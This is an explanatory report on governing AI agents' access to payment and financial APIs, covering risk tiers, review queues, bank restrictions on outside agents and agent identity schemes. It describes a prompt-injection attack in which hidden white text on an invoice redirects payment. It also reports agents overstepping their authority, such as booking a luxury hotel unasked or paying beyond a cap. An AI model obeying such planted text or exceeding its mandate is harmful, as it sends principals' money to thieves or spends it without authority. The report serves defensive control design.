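# Controlling AI Agents' Access to Payment and Financial APIs: Risk Tiers, Review Queues and Responsibility

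## What happens when an AI agent calls a payment service

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, including calls to other services. To make payments, it calls financial APIs, which let software read financial data or send instructions to a bank, card processor, broker or wallet. Companies and consumers now connect agents to these APIs to pay suppliers, issue refunds, move deposits and buy goods. The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts is the principal, however much the agent does alone. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes software taking over the day-to-day action while the legal principal remains a human or an institution.

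Gong observes that a bad trading signal from a model that only gives advice moves no assets by itself, whereas a payment instruction changes rights and obligations. Gong therefore defines the subject by a system's power to start a transaction, largely regardless of how clever the system is. Under this definition, a crude script with authority over a wallet may be included, while a fluent customer-service bot that cannot create an obligation is not.

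The worked example throughout this report is an invented marketplace, and all figures about it are invented too. Its agents make 200,000 payment calls a day to refund buyers, pay out sellers, pay supplier invoices and buy cloud services.

### From invoice to settlement

Suppose the marketplace owes a packaging supplier $8,400. A finance manager has told the agent to pay supplier invoices on the day they fall due, and can stop everything that follows by narrowing or withdrawing that instruction. The invoice arrives by email. The agent uses its language model to extract the payee, amount, due date and bank account from the text, then compares them with the purchase order. At this point the agent can stop and ask if it has been instructed to, and its operator can switch it off.

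Next the agent proposes a payment by sending a structured call. The call goes first to the gateway, the service between the agent and the financial API that allows, denies or holds each call. The gateway can check the bank account against the one on file, the amount against a cap (a maximum for one payment or for all payments in a period) and the number of calls against a velocity limit (a maximum number in a period). It can also handle calls by risk tier, a group of calls that could do similar harm and are therefore treated the same way. A hold suspends a call until a person or a further check releases it, and the held calls that need a human decision form the review queue. Some calls in the queue turn out to be correct, and the number of these false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all calls that are wrong. Both the staff who write the gateway's rules and the reviewer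 who opens a held call can stop the payment at this stage.

An allowed call reaches the bank, which checks the company's credentials and balance, screens the payee against sanctions lists, and may score the payment for fraud risk. The bank can refuse or delay the payment. But it does not know whether the packaging arrived, so the gateway is usually the last place where anyone can compare the payment with the reason for it.

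The payment rail, the system that carries the payment (a card network, bank transfer scheme or blockchain), then settles it. The payment eventually reaches finality, the point after which nobody can undo it without the recipient's cooperation or a legal process. The sender can still request a recall, but the request may fail.

That chain can be stopped at several points only if different people control them. In many finance departments, one person adds a supplier, another approves the invoice and a third releases the money. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement, the accounting system and payment rails can put all those controls under a single identity.

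### Who decides and who executes

The same $8,400 payment can be made under three arrangements, which Peter Ruggle, a Swiss lawyer, distinguishes by who makes the decision and who carries it out.

In the first, AI recommends and a person approves. The payments company Stripe launched its Link wallet for agents this way. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, a person must review each spending request before the agent receives a card or token to pay with. As of October 2026 the wallet still required approval of every purchase, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026), and Stripe listed budget controls as a future function.

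In the second case, a person makes the decision and AI carries it out. Ruggle gives the example of a voice assistant that transfers 50 Swiss francs on command. He considers this legally unremarkable because the technology is only a channel for the person's instruction.

In the third, AI decides and executes within a mandate, a recorded and often cryptographically signed grant of authority that states what an agent may pay for and within what limits. Ruggle imagines a customer who asks for a suitable hotel in Geneva next week for no more than CHF 700, without knowing which hotel the agent will book or at what price. A standing order also authorises payments in advance, but it fixes the amount, payee and frequency, whereas the hotel mandate sets only limits and lets the agent both choose the hotel and pay for it. Products of this kind are on sale. *From loan calls to checkout, fintechs put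 AI at the core* (Kawale, 2026) reports that Cashfree, an Indian payments company, launched a wallet on 24 November 2026 in which users load money and set a budget and rules for their agents. For now, the wallet only pays bills.

The marketplace's invoice falls under the second arrangement if a person approved it and the agent only pays it on time, and under the third if the agent also judges whether the invoice is valid. The API call may look identical in both cases, which is one reason a gateway needs information beyond the call itself.

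Businesses seem divided about how much control over payments to give AI agents. *What businesses really think about agentic payments* (2026), from the payments company GoCardless, surveyed 300 UK businesses about payments that AI starts for their customers. Of these, 40% wanted to approve every payment action themselves, 27% would let an agent change schedules within set rules, and 21% would accept recurring permissions with a cap. GoCardless sells the kind of capped bank payment it asked about, so the interest in pilots it also reports may be overstated.

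### Three layers, and where the model should stop

Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), divide the payment chain into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent interprets the goal, searches, compares options and produces a structured request. The authorisation layer tests that request against fixed rules: the mandate, company policy and legal checks. A request that passes becomes a payment instruction, and one that fails either stops there or goes back to the agent for revision. The settlement layer executes the instruction without reinterpreting or optimising it. For the marketplace, reading the invoice and proposing the payment belong to the intent layer, the gateway and the bank's checks belong to the authorisation layer, and the payment rail belongs to the settlement layer.

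Davidovic and Tourpe want model-based judgement to stay in the first layer. A language model picks each next piece of text by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same invoice and prompt can yield different outputs on two runs. Operators can turn the sampling down to make output steadier, and in finance they typically do. Davidovic and Tourpe respond that even a steady model is not guaranteed to reproduce a particular decision, and that its decision on a single transaction does not follow a rule that a lawyer or auditor could interpret. Authorisation and settlement need decisions that are reproducible and follow such a rule, because a final payment may be impossible to undo and somebody may later have to show why it went through. People still choose the rules, including the thresholds and the sanctions lists, but the rules must be applied mechanically.

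The note presents its framework as normative, describing how agentic payments ought to work, with emerging practice as a guide, and does not claim to describe every existing system. Payment companies have scored fraud with neural networks since the 1990s, and the note itself describes a Visa tool that scores bank transfers in milliseconds and automatically approves, declines or flags them. A statistical model clearly contributes to authorisation there. One can still defend the separation between models and authorisation by saying that the model supplies a score and a fixed threshold decides. This is close to the note's own position that money-laundering models may inform the controls but do not authorise. That defence seems fair for a narrow classifier whose score a bank can log and recompute. It would be much weaker for a gateway that uses a second language model to judge whether an invoice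 looks acceptable.

### What each rail allows afterwards

The cost of a wrong authorisation depends on the payment rail. In the table, ACH (automated clearing house) is the US network that moves transfers and direct debits between banks in batches. A stablecoin is a blockchain token whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to that of a currency, usually the dollar. The entries give the usual position, but scheme rules, contracts and national law change the details.

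| Rail | Speed | Finality | Route to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Approval in seconds; the merchant typically gets the money days later | Late: disputes stay open for weeks or months | Merchant refund, or a chargeback through the cardholder's bank |
| ACH or direct debit | Same day to a few business days | Debits stay open to return for a set period, usually longer for consumers than for businesses | Bank return of an unauthorised debit; sender's reversal for narrow errors such as a duplicate |
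| Wires | Minutes to a day within a country, often longer across borders | On settlement | Recall request, which normally needs the recipient's consent; otherwise the courts |
| Instant transfers | Seconds, usually at any hour | Within seconds | Request for return of funds; some countries compensate fraud victims without undoing the payment |
| Stablecoins | Seconds to minutes, at any hour | Technically final once the network confirms | Recipient sends the money back; some issuers can freeze tokens |

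Two entries in the table need caveats. A stablecoin transfer that no one can technically reverse may still not be legally final, because finality depends on explicit legal recognition, as Davidovic and Tourpe point out. The chargeback, the most generous remedy listed, assumes that purchases happen at human speed and that there is one clear order to dispute. Visa acknowledges in *Agentic payments from the ground up* that once agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour, there is no settled way to unwind a payment that went wrong.

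### How a payment goes wrong

The agent may misunderstand a document, for example by reading $8,400 as $84,000 or paying a reminder as if it were a new invoice. Language models also still invent plausible details, though Davidovic and Tourpe note that newer generations do so less. Clerks make similar mistakes, but they work more slowly. An agent that misreads a supplier's new invoice template may misread every invoice that uses it, and on an instant payment rail the money is gone before the first complaint. If the marketplace's agents got one call in 10,000 wrong (an invented rate), 200,000 calls a day would produce 20 wrong payments. The fault is hard to find because the agent's output varies, so an engineer who reruns the failed invoice may see the agent process it correctly.

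An attacker can also manipulate the agent. A single fake supplier request is often enough to send company cash to the wrong account, according to PYMNTS's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, and an agent that reads supplier email is exposed to the same fraud. It is also exposed to prompt injection, in which text placed in material the agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. For example, a line of white type at the foot of an invoice might say that the supplier has changed banks. Because an agent's output varies, an attack that usually fails can succeed when repeated. If such a line works once in a hundred tries and the tries are independent, a hundred invoices give the attacker a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 63%, and invoices cost almost nothing to send. High payment volume makes the fake invoices harder to spot, and a fast payment system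 lets the thief move the money on before anyone looks. Only 12% of the 150 US treasury and finance executives in the PYMNTS survey, conducted with the payments firm Bottomline, strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with payment speed and volume.

The remaining cause is an agent that acts beyond its instructions without anyone interfering. Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents* recounts that Ilan Zerbib, founder of the agent-payments company Sapiom, asked his own agent to help find a nice hotel in Tokyo, and it booked three nights at a luxury property without his permission. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens. The agent may also have misunderstood "help find" to include booking, and it can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or went beyond them.

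Ruggle gives a clearer example of overreach, in which an agent with a limit of CHF 500 pays CHF 750. He contrasts this with an agent that has a CHF 450 limit and buys a non-rebookable flight for CHF 440 when a flexible ticket cost CHF 445. The second agent stayed within its authority but chose badly, and no cap would have caught the mistake. Overreach can also build up through many fast payments. Forty payments of $250 each fall under a $500 per-payment limit but total $10,000, perhaps within a minute. Since behaviour varies from run to run, an agent that asked permission for its last fifty bookings may not ask for the next.

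### How much agents pay today

The transaction counts that companies have published cover mostly very small stablecoin payments, and they differ. Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report for the crypto trading firm Keyrock, counts $73 million across 176 million blockchain payments. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) gives the period as May 2025 to April 2026. The average payment is about 41 cents, but the median is between 1 and 10 cents, and 76% of payments are below 30 cents, roughly the fixed fee on a card payment. These figures imply that the largest quarter of the payments accounts for more than two-thirds of the money.

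The payments in Harvey's count ran over x402, a protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase that lets a website ask for a stablecoin payment as part of an ordinary web exchange. Visa, with the data firm Artemis, also counted x402 payments but removed the test activity and wash activity (money circulated to inflate the numbers) that it could identify. That left about $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments up to 21 April 2026, or about 14 cents each, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent. The filtered total is about a fifth of Keyrock's and is the better guide to real purchases. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a higher adjusted total of $19 million from a joint Visa and Artemis analysis, with roughly 4,000 wallets accounting for about 90% of the spending.

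Consumer purchases by AI agents are growing quickly. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily spending through Stripe's agent wallet rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November 2026, though Stripe did not disclose the amounts. The same article says that agents booked about 500 of roughly 320 million Uber trips and orders in the last week of October, and that JPMorgan Chase bars outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told investors that the market was in its "early days" and its numbers were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

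The evidence on supplier invoices, the payments that would worry the marketplace most, is even thinner and consists of surveys about intentions. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals*, 31% of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses wanted AI from their bank to track expenses and bills, but only 21% wanted it to pay the bills.

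## Deciding which agents may connect, and how

Small businesses in the PYMNTS survey were more willing to let AI track their bills than pay them. A bank or company makes a similar distinction when it decides what an outside agent may do. It can block the agent, let it read data, let it propose payments that a person submits, give it limited power to pay, or let it use the customer's full login.

### From a block to a full login

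Blocking all agents is the easiest policy to explain, and it can serve as a stopgap until liability for bad payments is settled. But a bank can only block the agents it recognises, and the policy treats a harmless budgeting assistant the same as an agent that might empty the account.

Read-only access is enough for a budgeting assistant. The agent can see balances and transactions, forecast cash or spot a duplicate charge, but any call that would move money fails. Some AI companies have chosen this level themselves. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Google gave its Gemini assistant a read-only view of spending through Google Wallet, and that Anthropic launched a similar tool in November 2026. Read-only access still carries some risk. In the US, an account number and the bank's routing number are often enough to start a direct debit, so a data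 feed that includes both gives whoever receives it part of what they need to make a payment.

With proposals, the agent prepares a payment or trade and a person submits it. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform this way in August 2026, as Hong (2026) describes in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. Customers could ask ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to analyse a portfolio or place a trade, but they had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. This gives a person a chance to catch each mistake before it costs money, but approvals take time. If each one took ten seconds (an invented figure), approving the marketplace's 200,000 daily calls would take about 556 hours a day.

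Scoped payment access removes that bottleneck by letting the agent pay by itself, within limits it cannot change. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* cites the US brokerage Robinhood, whose accounts for agents keep their funds separate from the customer's other money, set limits and include a kill switch. If such an account cannot borrow, the most an agent can lose is its balance. However, the organisation has to build and maintain the interface, and a badly chosen limit can still allow large unwanted payments.

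Customers use a full login because it needs no new interface. The agent signs in to the bank's website as the customer would and can do anything the website allows, including tasks for which the bank has no API. It can also do things the customer didn't think about, such as adding a payee or changing the phone number on the account.

The marketplace can give each of its agents a different level of access, and none of them needs the finance director's bank password. A cash-forecasting agent needs only read access. The refund agent could have scoped access that lets it send money only to the card the buyer used. The supplier-invoice agent might start by only proposing payments, until its record justifies more access.

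### Why a password hides the agent

A bank's website checks a password, and often a code sent to the customer's phone, then opens a session with all of the customer's permissions. An agent can pass these checks if the customer gives it the password and the code, so the code no longer shows that the person holding the phone is the one logging in. A legal summary in the National Law Review describes such an agent as "indistinguishable from the customer to the bank's systems", with the same permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail.

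Banks can sometimes tell an agent from a customer because they also look at the device and at behaviour, and an agent's session often comes from its provider's servers rather than the customer's laptop. Charles Schwab, the US brokerage, already catches some agents this way or by similar means. But these signals are only clues. A commentary in Digital Transactions (2026), whose author's firm works with banks, warns that those banks cannot reliably tell a customer from an agent acting for one. Fraud models trained on human behaviour can flag legitimate agents and pass dangerous ones. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that a senior bank official told Axios that banks also struggle to tell one agent from another, or an authorised agent from one that has gone rogue.

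A bank can control an agent more firmly when the agent has its own identity. The customer logs in on the bank's own page, so the agent never learns the password. The customer then names the agent and picks the accounts and actions it may use. The bank issues the agent a token, a string the agent sends with every call. The token is "scoped", meaning the bank has tied it to a list of permitted actions and usually to an expiry date.

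The bank's log can now show that a particular agent, acting for a particular customer, read a balance at 09:14 and tried to send $900 at 09:15. With a shared password, the log would show only that the customer did both. The bank can also set separate limits for the agent, so a customer who may send $10,000 a day can have an agent that may send $200, or nothing. If the agent misbehaves, the customer or the bank can cancel its token without affecting the customer's own login or other connected apps. A customer who shared a password has to change it, and the agent may already have registered its own device. The National Law Review summary therefore advises banks to prepare to reset device registrations as well as credentials.

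The same reasoning applies inside the marketplace. If its refund, payout, invoice and cloud-buying agents all share one API key, the company has to block 200,000 calls a day to stop one faulty agent.

Not every connection through an intermediary works this way. According to Mother Jones, Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other apps, sometimes stores the customer's bank login and sometimes gets access through the bank's own portal, which keeps the password private. A modern connection standard doesn't make access safe by itself either. Schwab is building connections with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data, but the read-only limit will come from the permissions Schwab sets, not from MCP, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

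Hidden instructions in an invoice can trick even an agent with a well-scoped token, and the resulting call will look entirely legitimate because its token is valid.

### What the banks decided in October 2026

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can read a user's bank balances through Plaid. Over the next few weeks, large US financial firms announced or reportedly adopted restrictions on outside agents.

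| Firm | Date in October | Restriction | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13th | No outside agents logging in with customers' credentials or acting in retail accounts | Balances and some other data through providers such as Plaid; no transfers or bill payments |
| Bank of America | 14th | Limits on agents' access to consumer deposits while the bank works out who is liable | Not specified |
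| Citigroup | 16th | No agent logins and no direct transactions on its digital platforms | Limited, read-only data through certain open-banking providers |
| Charles Schwab | 16th | Blocks on unauthorised agents, including Muse | Planned connections for balances and research, without power to move money |
| Morgan Stanley | 22nd, as reported | Block on third-party agents, according to unnamed sources | A separate channel for corporate clients' agents, announced in June |

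JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced its policy on an earnings call, and a spokeswoman confirmed it. He ruled out "just any outside agent", which leaves room for approved ones, and said the bank was building tools to protect customers. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* reports that the bank has set no date for letting agents act in accounts directly. The Paypers reports that Bank of America, which set out its position in a CNBC interview, also wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

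Despite its block, Morgan Stanley lets some corporate clients connect their own agents to its platforms for administering employee share plans. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* reports that the firm plans to extend this to all 3,400 such clients by next year. A corporate client with a contract and a dedicated connection is much easier to identify than an unknown agent holding a customer's password.

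Under terms effective from 24 November, Wells Fargo treats an agent's transactions as the customer's own rather than blocking agents outright. PNC's new agreement, effective in December, bars outside agents from transacting unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

### How much rogue activity has anyone confirmed?

The more alarming claims rest on unnamed sources. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 22 October, described unvetted agents inside US bank accounts and banks rushing to contain the risk. It also reported that some agents had apparently acted without instructions from their users. Reuters then confirmed through two unnamed people that major banks were blocking agents, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), but the claim about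 agents acting without instructions still came from Axios.

Mills gave a calmer account to CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, saying the agents were largely following their users' instructions and had not hacked or drained accounts. Her example of an unapproved action was an agent that called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder, which could be a nuisance for a call centre but is much less serious than theft.

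Gulf News notes that no report has confirmed that a customer lost money through this activity, and Axios did not say how many accounts were involved. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the firm had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, although sources said it had started blocking outside agents. Both statements can be true, since a firm may block agents as a precaution. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocked "tens and twenties" of attempts each week, a tiny number for a firm of its size. That count includes only the agents that Schwab recognised, so it is a poor guide to those that got through.

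On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". According to NDTV, Mayes declined to name the other companies or the Arizona banks her office had contacted, or to describe the banks' responses. No further details appear to have become public by early December 2026, and the investigation may end without charges. The word "infiltration" suggests something more hostile than most of the activity Mills described, in which customers had handed over their own passwords.

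### Protecting customers or protecting cheap deposits

The banks cite security and liability as reasons for the blocks. An agent with a customer's password can do more than it needs to, its provider may store the password insecurely, and the bank cannot limit an agent it cannot identify. According to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*, Amazon raised a similar concern when it blocked Muse from its shop in September, saying the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. A person in the banking industry told Reuters that a transaction cannot be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared the login, which makes it unclear what the bank owes when an agent misuses the login.

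Sceptics point to the money banks could lose if agents connect. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could sweep idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. At 3.3%, a customer with $10,000 would earn $330 a year instead of $10. Banks use these low-interest deposits to fund loans, and lenders have themselves warned regulators that agents could move them.

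Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, gave the widely quoted estimate of what this might cost. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings, The Paypers reports. This is better read as an upper bound than a forecast, because it assumes the banks would pay 3% on every dollar, and much of that money sits in accounts to cover wages, rent and bills. If agents forced the banks to pay 3% on a quarter of these deposits, the cost would be roughly $12 billion a year.

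The October policies fit both explanations. Read-only access is the cautious choice for security, but it also preserves the customer inertia that lets banks pay little interest on deposits. An agent may tell a customer about a better rate, but the customer still has to move the money. JPMorgan's pilot of its own tool, Smart Cash, is similarly ambiguous. The tool forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to earn more interest, so the bank does not object to automated transfers as such, but it may prefer to control where the money goes.

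Both motives are probably at work. Their relative weight will be easier to judge once banks can identify agents and cap their payments. A bank worried mainly about security should then be willing to let an approved agent move a customer's savings to a rival bank. If it still allows transfers only between its own accounts, the case that it is protecting its deposits becomes much stronger.

### The case for letting agents in

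David Sacks, whom CBS News identifies as the White House AI czar, argues that most of the activity in the Axios report involved customers who had asked agents to act for them. He wrote that this may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack. In his post, quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), Sacks urged banks to support agents that users direct, and cited American Express, whose authorised connection in Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access. His position is closer to the banks' than the headlines suggest, since he called read-only access "a sensible interim step" and accepted that full access with a user's credentials belongs in a different risk category.

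In ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026), Theo Wasserberg of the fintech company Embat argues that agents should work under mandates with limits, dual approvals and an audit trail, and should not hold open-ended credentials. Firms have long used such mandates in corporate banking to let others act on their accounts. The analogy is useful for access, though a human signatory is easier to question than an agent and far slower to repeat a mistake.

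Consumers seem unsure about letting agents pay. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports research in which half of Americans said they had made a retail purchase with AI's help, but only 24% would let an agent both shop and pay. A blanket block takes the choice away from that 24%, which is a significant drawback if agents can be connected safely.

Before the October blocks, six banks tried to describe safe conditions for agentic commerce, meaning purchases that agents make for people. ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles on 22 September 2026 that aim to give customers and merchants choice and control over how they pay and get paid. The banks warned that criminals could impersonate agents or merchants, and that some providers might steer payments towards methods with weaker safeguards.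 They also complained that liability is unclear and that dispute procedures leave out some of the parties involved. Three weeks after publishing the principles with the other banks, Bank of America announced its restrictions, citing the same liability problem.

### The unsettled right to connect

US law might eventually decide part of the dispute. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, gives consumers a right to their own account data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule implementing this right. The rule would have required banks to share data free of charge, through dedicated interfaces, with third parties that a customer authorised. The CFPB wanted to end screen scraping, in which an app logs in with the customer's password and copies what it finds.

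Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The bureau began reconsidering the rule in August 2025 and sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. It appears not to have published the text by early December. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the bureau is moving to lift the ban on fees. According to experts in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026), either banks or fintech companies would sue, depending on the fees.

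Fees would give banks a reason to welcome agents. JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid over data access ended with Plaid agreeing to pay. The CFPB must also decide who counts as a consumer's authorised representative, and its decision could include agents in the rule or exclude them. Even a broad definition would mainly secure access to data and would not oblige a bank to let an agent send payments.

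### Telling one agent from another

An approved connection is only useful if the organisation can recognise the agent using it. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy that sets out how a personal agent identifies itself to a company, gets the customer's permission and carries out a task. Meta told Fortune that the protocol is meant to make clear when an agent is acting for a customer.

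Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to address the same problem at online shops. An approved agent uses a private cryptographic key to sign the web requests it sends to a merchant. The merchant looks up the matching public key and checks the signature. The signature covers the merchant's address and expires quickly, so a thief who copies a request cannot use it at another shop or save it for later. The request also shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents, and gives them their own card tokens so the cardholder's bank can recognise their purchases.

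These schemes identify only agents that sign their requests. An agent that logs in with a customer's password instead still looks like the customer, so a bank or marketplace that adopts such a scheme also has to discourage password logins and offer a connection good enough that customers will use it. The marketplace could let buyers' signed agents place orders and ask unsigned ones to hand over to the buyer at checkout, accepting that some agents will pass as human.

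## Sorting financial API calls into risk tiers

Once the marketplace knows which agent is calling, its gateway still has to assess how much harm the call could do. The agent's general level of independence is a poor guide, because a single agent can make both trivial and ruinous calls. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, grades agents from Level 0, where the agent only advises, to Level 3, where people set goals and constraints but approve no individual transaction. At Level 1, the agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits and people handle the exceptions. Someone still has to decide which types to approve. Davidovic and Tourpe want a person to approve high-risk or high-value payments, which leaves each organisation to define "high-risk". Risk tiers provide a definition that a gateway can apply to each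 call.

### From a list of calls to a tier

Sorting API calls into risk tiers starts with a list of every operation the agent's credentials can reach, including those nobody meant it to use. If a refund agent's API key also lets it edit supplier records, that operation goes on the list, and the best response is usually to remove the permission.

For each operation, staff then write one sentence describing the worst credible result, including who loses what. The description should be specific enough to score, such as "A thief's account is added to the accounts our agents may pay" rather than "fraud risk". A credible result can involve a misread document, a hidden instruction or an error that repeats until someone notices, but it shouldn't depend on a long chain of coincidences.

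Staff score that result on six criteria. The amount at risk is the most that one call could move, which may be far more than the agent intended. Finality is how much of that money the company would not recover, given the payment rail. The payee criterion is whether the company has dealt with this recipient at this bank account before.

The other three criteria cover harm that the payment amount doesn't show. A call changes future authority if it affects what later calls may do, for example by adding a payee or starting a subscription. Repetition is the number of times an error could recur before something stops it, multiplied by the cost each time. Data exposure is what data the call reveals and what a thief could do with that data.

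All six criteria are scored on the same scale of harm, so that a 3 for data exposure can be compared with a 3 for amount. An $8 instant transfer is as final as an $80,000 one, but the company can lose only $8 by being unable to reverse it, so its finality gets a low score. The marketplace's scale below is invented, and a larger or smaller company would set different dollar boundaries.

| Score and tier | Worst credible harm | Treatment |
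|---|---|---|
| 0 | None worth measuring | Allow and log |
| 1 | Up to $100 | Allow within caps and velocity limits |
| 2 | Up to $10,000 | Allow if extra automatic checks pass, otherwise hold |
| 3 | More than $10,000, or no clear upper limit | Hold for a person |
| 4 | Loosens the controls on the agents themselves | Block for agents; only staff may do it |

Each call's tier is the highest of its six scores, and the tier determines how the call is handled. The last step is to record an owner, a review date and the events that should trigger an earlier review, such as an API update, a new payment rail or a loss.

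Two people should score each call separately before they compare scores. Mao and colleagues similarly had two coders label 30 entries by where an attack starts and where it does harm. The coders agreed closely on the 17 entries that both labeled in full, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.83 and 0.87, but the other 13 lacked a full label from at least one coder. In a tiering exercise, the calls that one scorer can't place probably need the most discussion.

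Ten of the marketplace's calls might come out like this:

| Call | Worst credible result | Scores above 0 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an exchange rate | The agent sees a slightly old rate | None | 0 |
| Read the company's balance | An outsider learns how much cash the company holds | Data 1 | 1 |
| Pay $8 by instant transfer to a known payee | The agent pays the bill ten times before a velocity limit stops it | Amount 1, finality 1, repetition 1 | 1 |
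| Refund $40 to the original card | The agent misreads the returns policy and makes 200 wrong refunds | Amount 1, finality 1, repetition 2 | 2 |
| Start a $90-a-month cloud subscription | The company pays for a year of a service nobody uses | Amount 1, finality 1, authority 2 | 2 |
| Export sellers' bank details | Thieves use the details against thousands of sellers | Data 3 | 3 |
| Add a payee | A thief's account joins the accounts agents may pay | Payee 3, authority 3 | 3 |
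| Change a payee's bank details | A supplier's future invoices all pay a thief | Payee 3, authority 3, repetition 3 | 3 |
| Send $80,000 by instant transfer to a new payee | A thief has the money within seconds | Amount 3, finality 3, payee 3, repetition 3 | 3 |
| Raise an agent's cap | Every later payment can exceed what the company intended | Authority 4 | 4 |

Averaging the scores would understate the risk of a call that could ruin the company in one way but is harmless in five others. Raising a cap scores 4 on one criterion and 0 on the other five, for an average of 0.67. The $40 refund scores 1, 1 and 2 on three criteria and 0 on the other three, so its average is also 0.67. A routine refund would therefore get the same treatment as a call that removes the limit on every refund after it.

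However, under the highest-score rule, one overcautious score out of six is enough to send a routine call to a person. Davidovic and Tourpe note that a payment waiting for approval can increase liquidity risk, the danger of not having cash where it is needed. The rule also puts a call with four scores of 2 in the same tier as a call with only one. The marketplace could require a written reason for every 3, and move a call up a tier if three or more criteria score 2.

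### One endpoint, several tiers

An endpoint is an API address that handles one type of request. The $8 payment and the $80,000 payment in the table may both use the same "create payment" endpoint. If the marketplace gave that endpoint a single tier, it would have to hold every $8 payment for human review or let the $80,000 one through without review.

A gateway therefore has to read the body of the call. In an example request from Model Context Protocol (2026), which describes the July revision of the standard, a header gives the tool's name and the body holds the arguments. If the request were to create a payment, the header would identify the action, but the amount and recipient would be only in the body.

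The practical solution is to give each operation a minimum tier and let the circumstances of the call raise it. The call itself doesn't include all of these, so the gateway has to look up when the company added the payee, when the bank details last changed and how much the agent has already paid that day. It should get these facts from the company's own records, because an agent that has read a malicious invoice may describe a thief as a long-standing supplier.

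"Known payee" also needs a careful definition. If one completed payment makes a payee known, a thief can send an $8 invoice on Monday and an $80,000 invoice on Tuesday. It would be safer to require a minimum age, bank details that someone has confirmed through a separate channel, and several payments without a complaint. A bank's check of the payee's name can help with part of this. EU rules have required euro-area payment providers to offer one on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, as The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) explains. A match makes it more likely that the account belongs to the named company, but it doesn't show that the marketplace owes that company anything.

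If the gateway can't read a detail it needs, the call should go to the higher tier. Batch files are easy to overlook, since one "submit batch" call could contain 400 payments. The gateway needs to open the file and score each payment as well as the total.

### Tiers with published numbers in European law

European payment law offers a precedent with figures. When a customer starts an electronic payment, banks in the EU must normally apply strong customer authentication. This means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out when a bank may skip this check.

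One exemption covers online payments of up to €30. It applies only if the customer's earlier online payments since the last authentication total no more than €100, or number no more than five. In either case, a thief could spend less than €200 before the bank had to authenticate the customer again. Without a cumulative limit, the thief could make any number of €30 payments.

A separate exemption, for transaction risk analysis, goes up to €500. How far a bank may use it depends on the bank's own fraud record:

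| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, online card payments | Maximum fraud rate, online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

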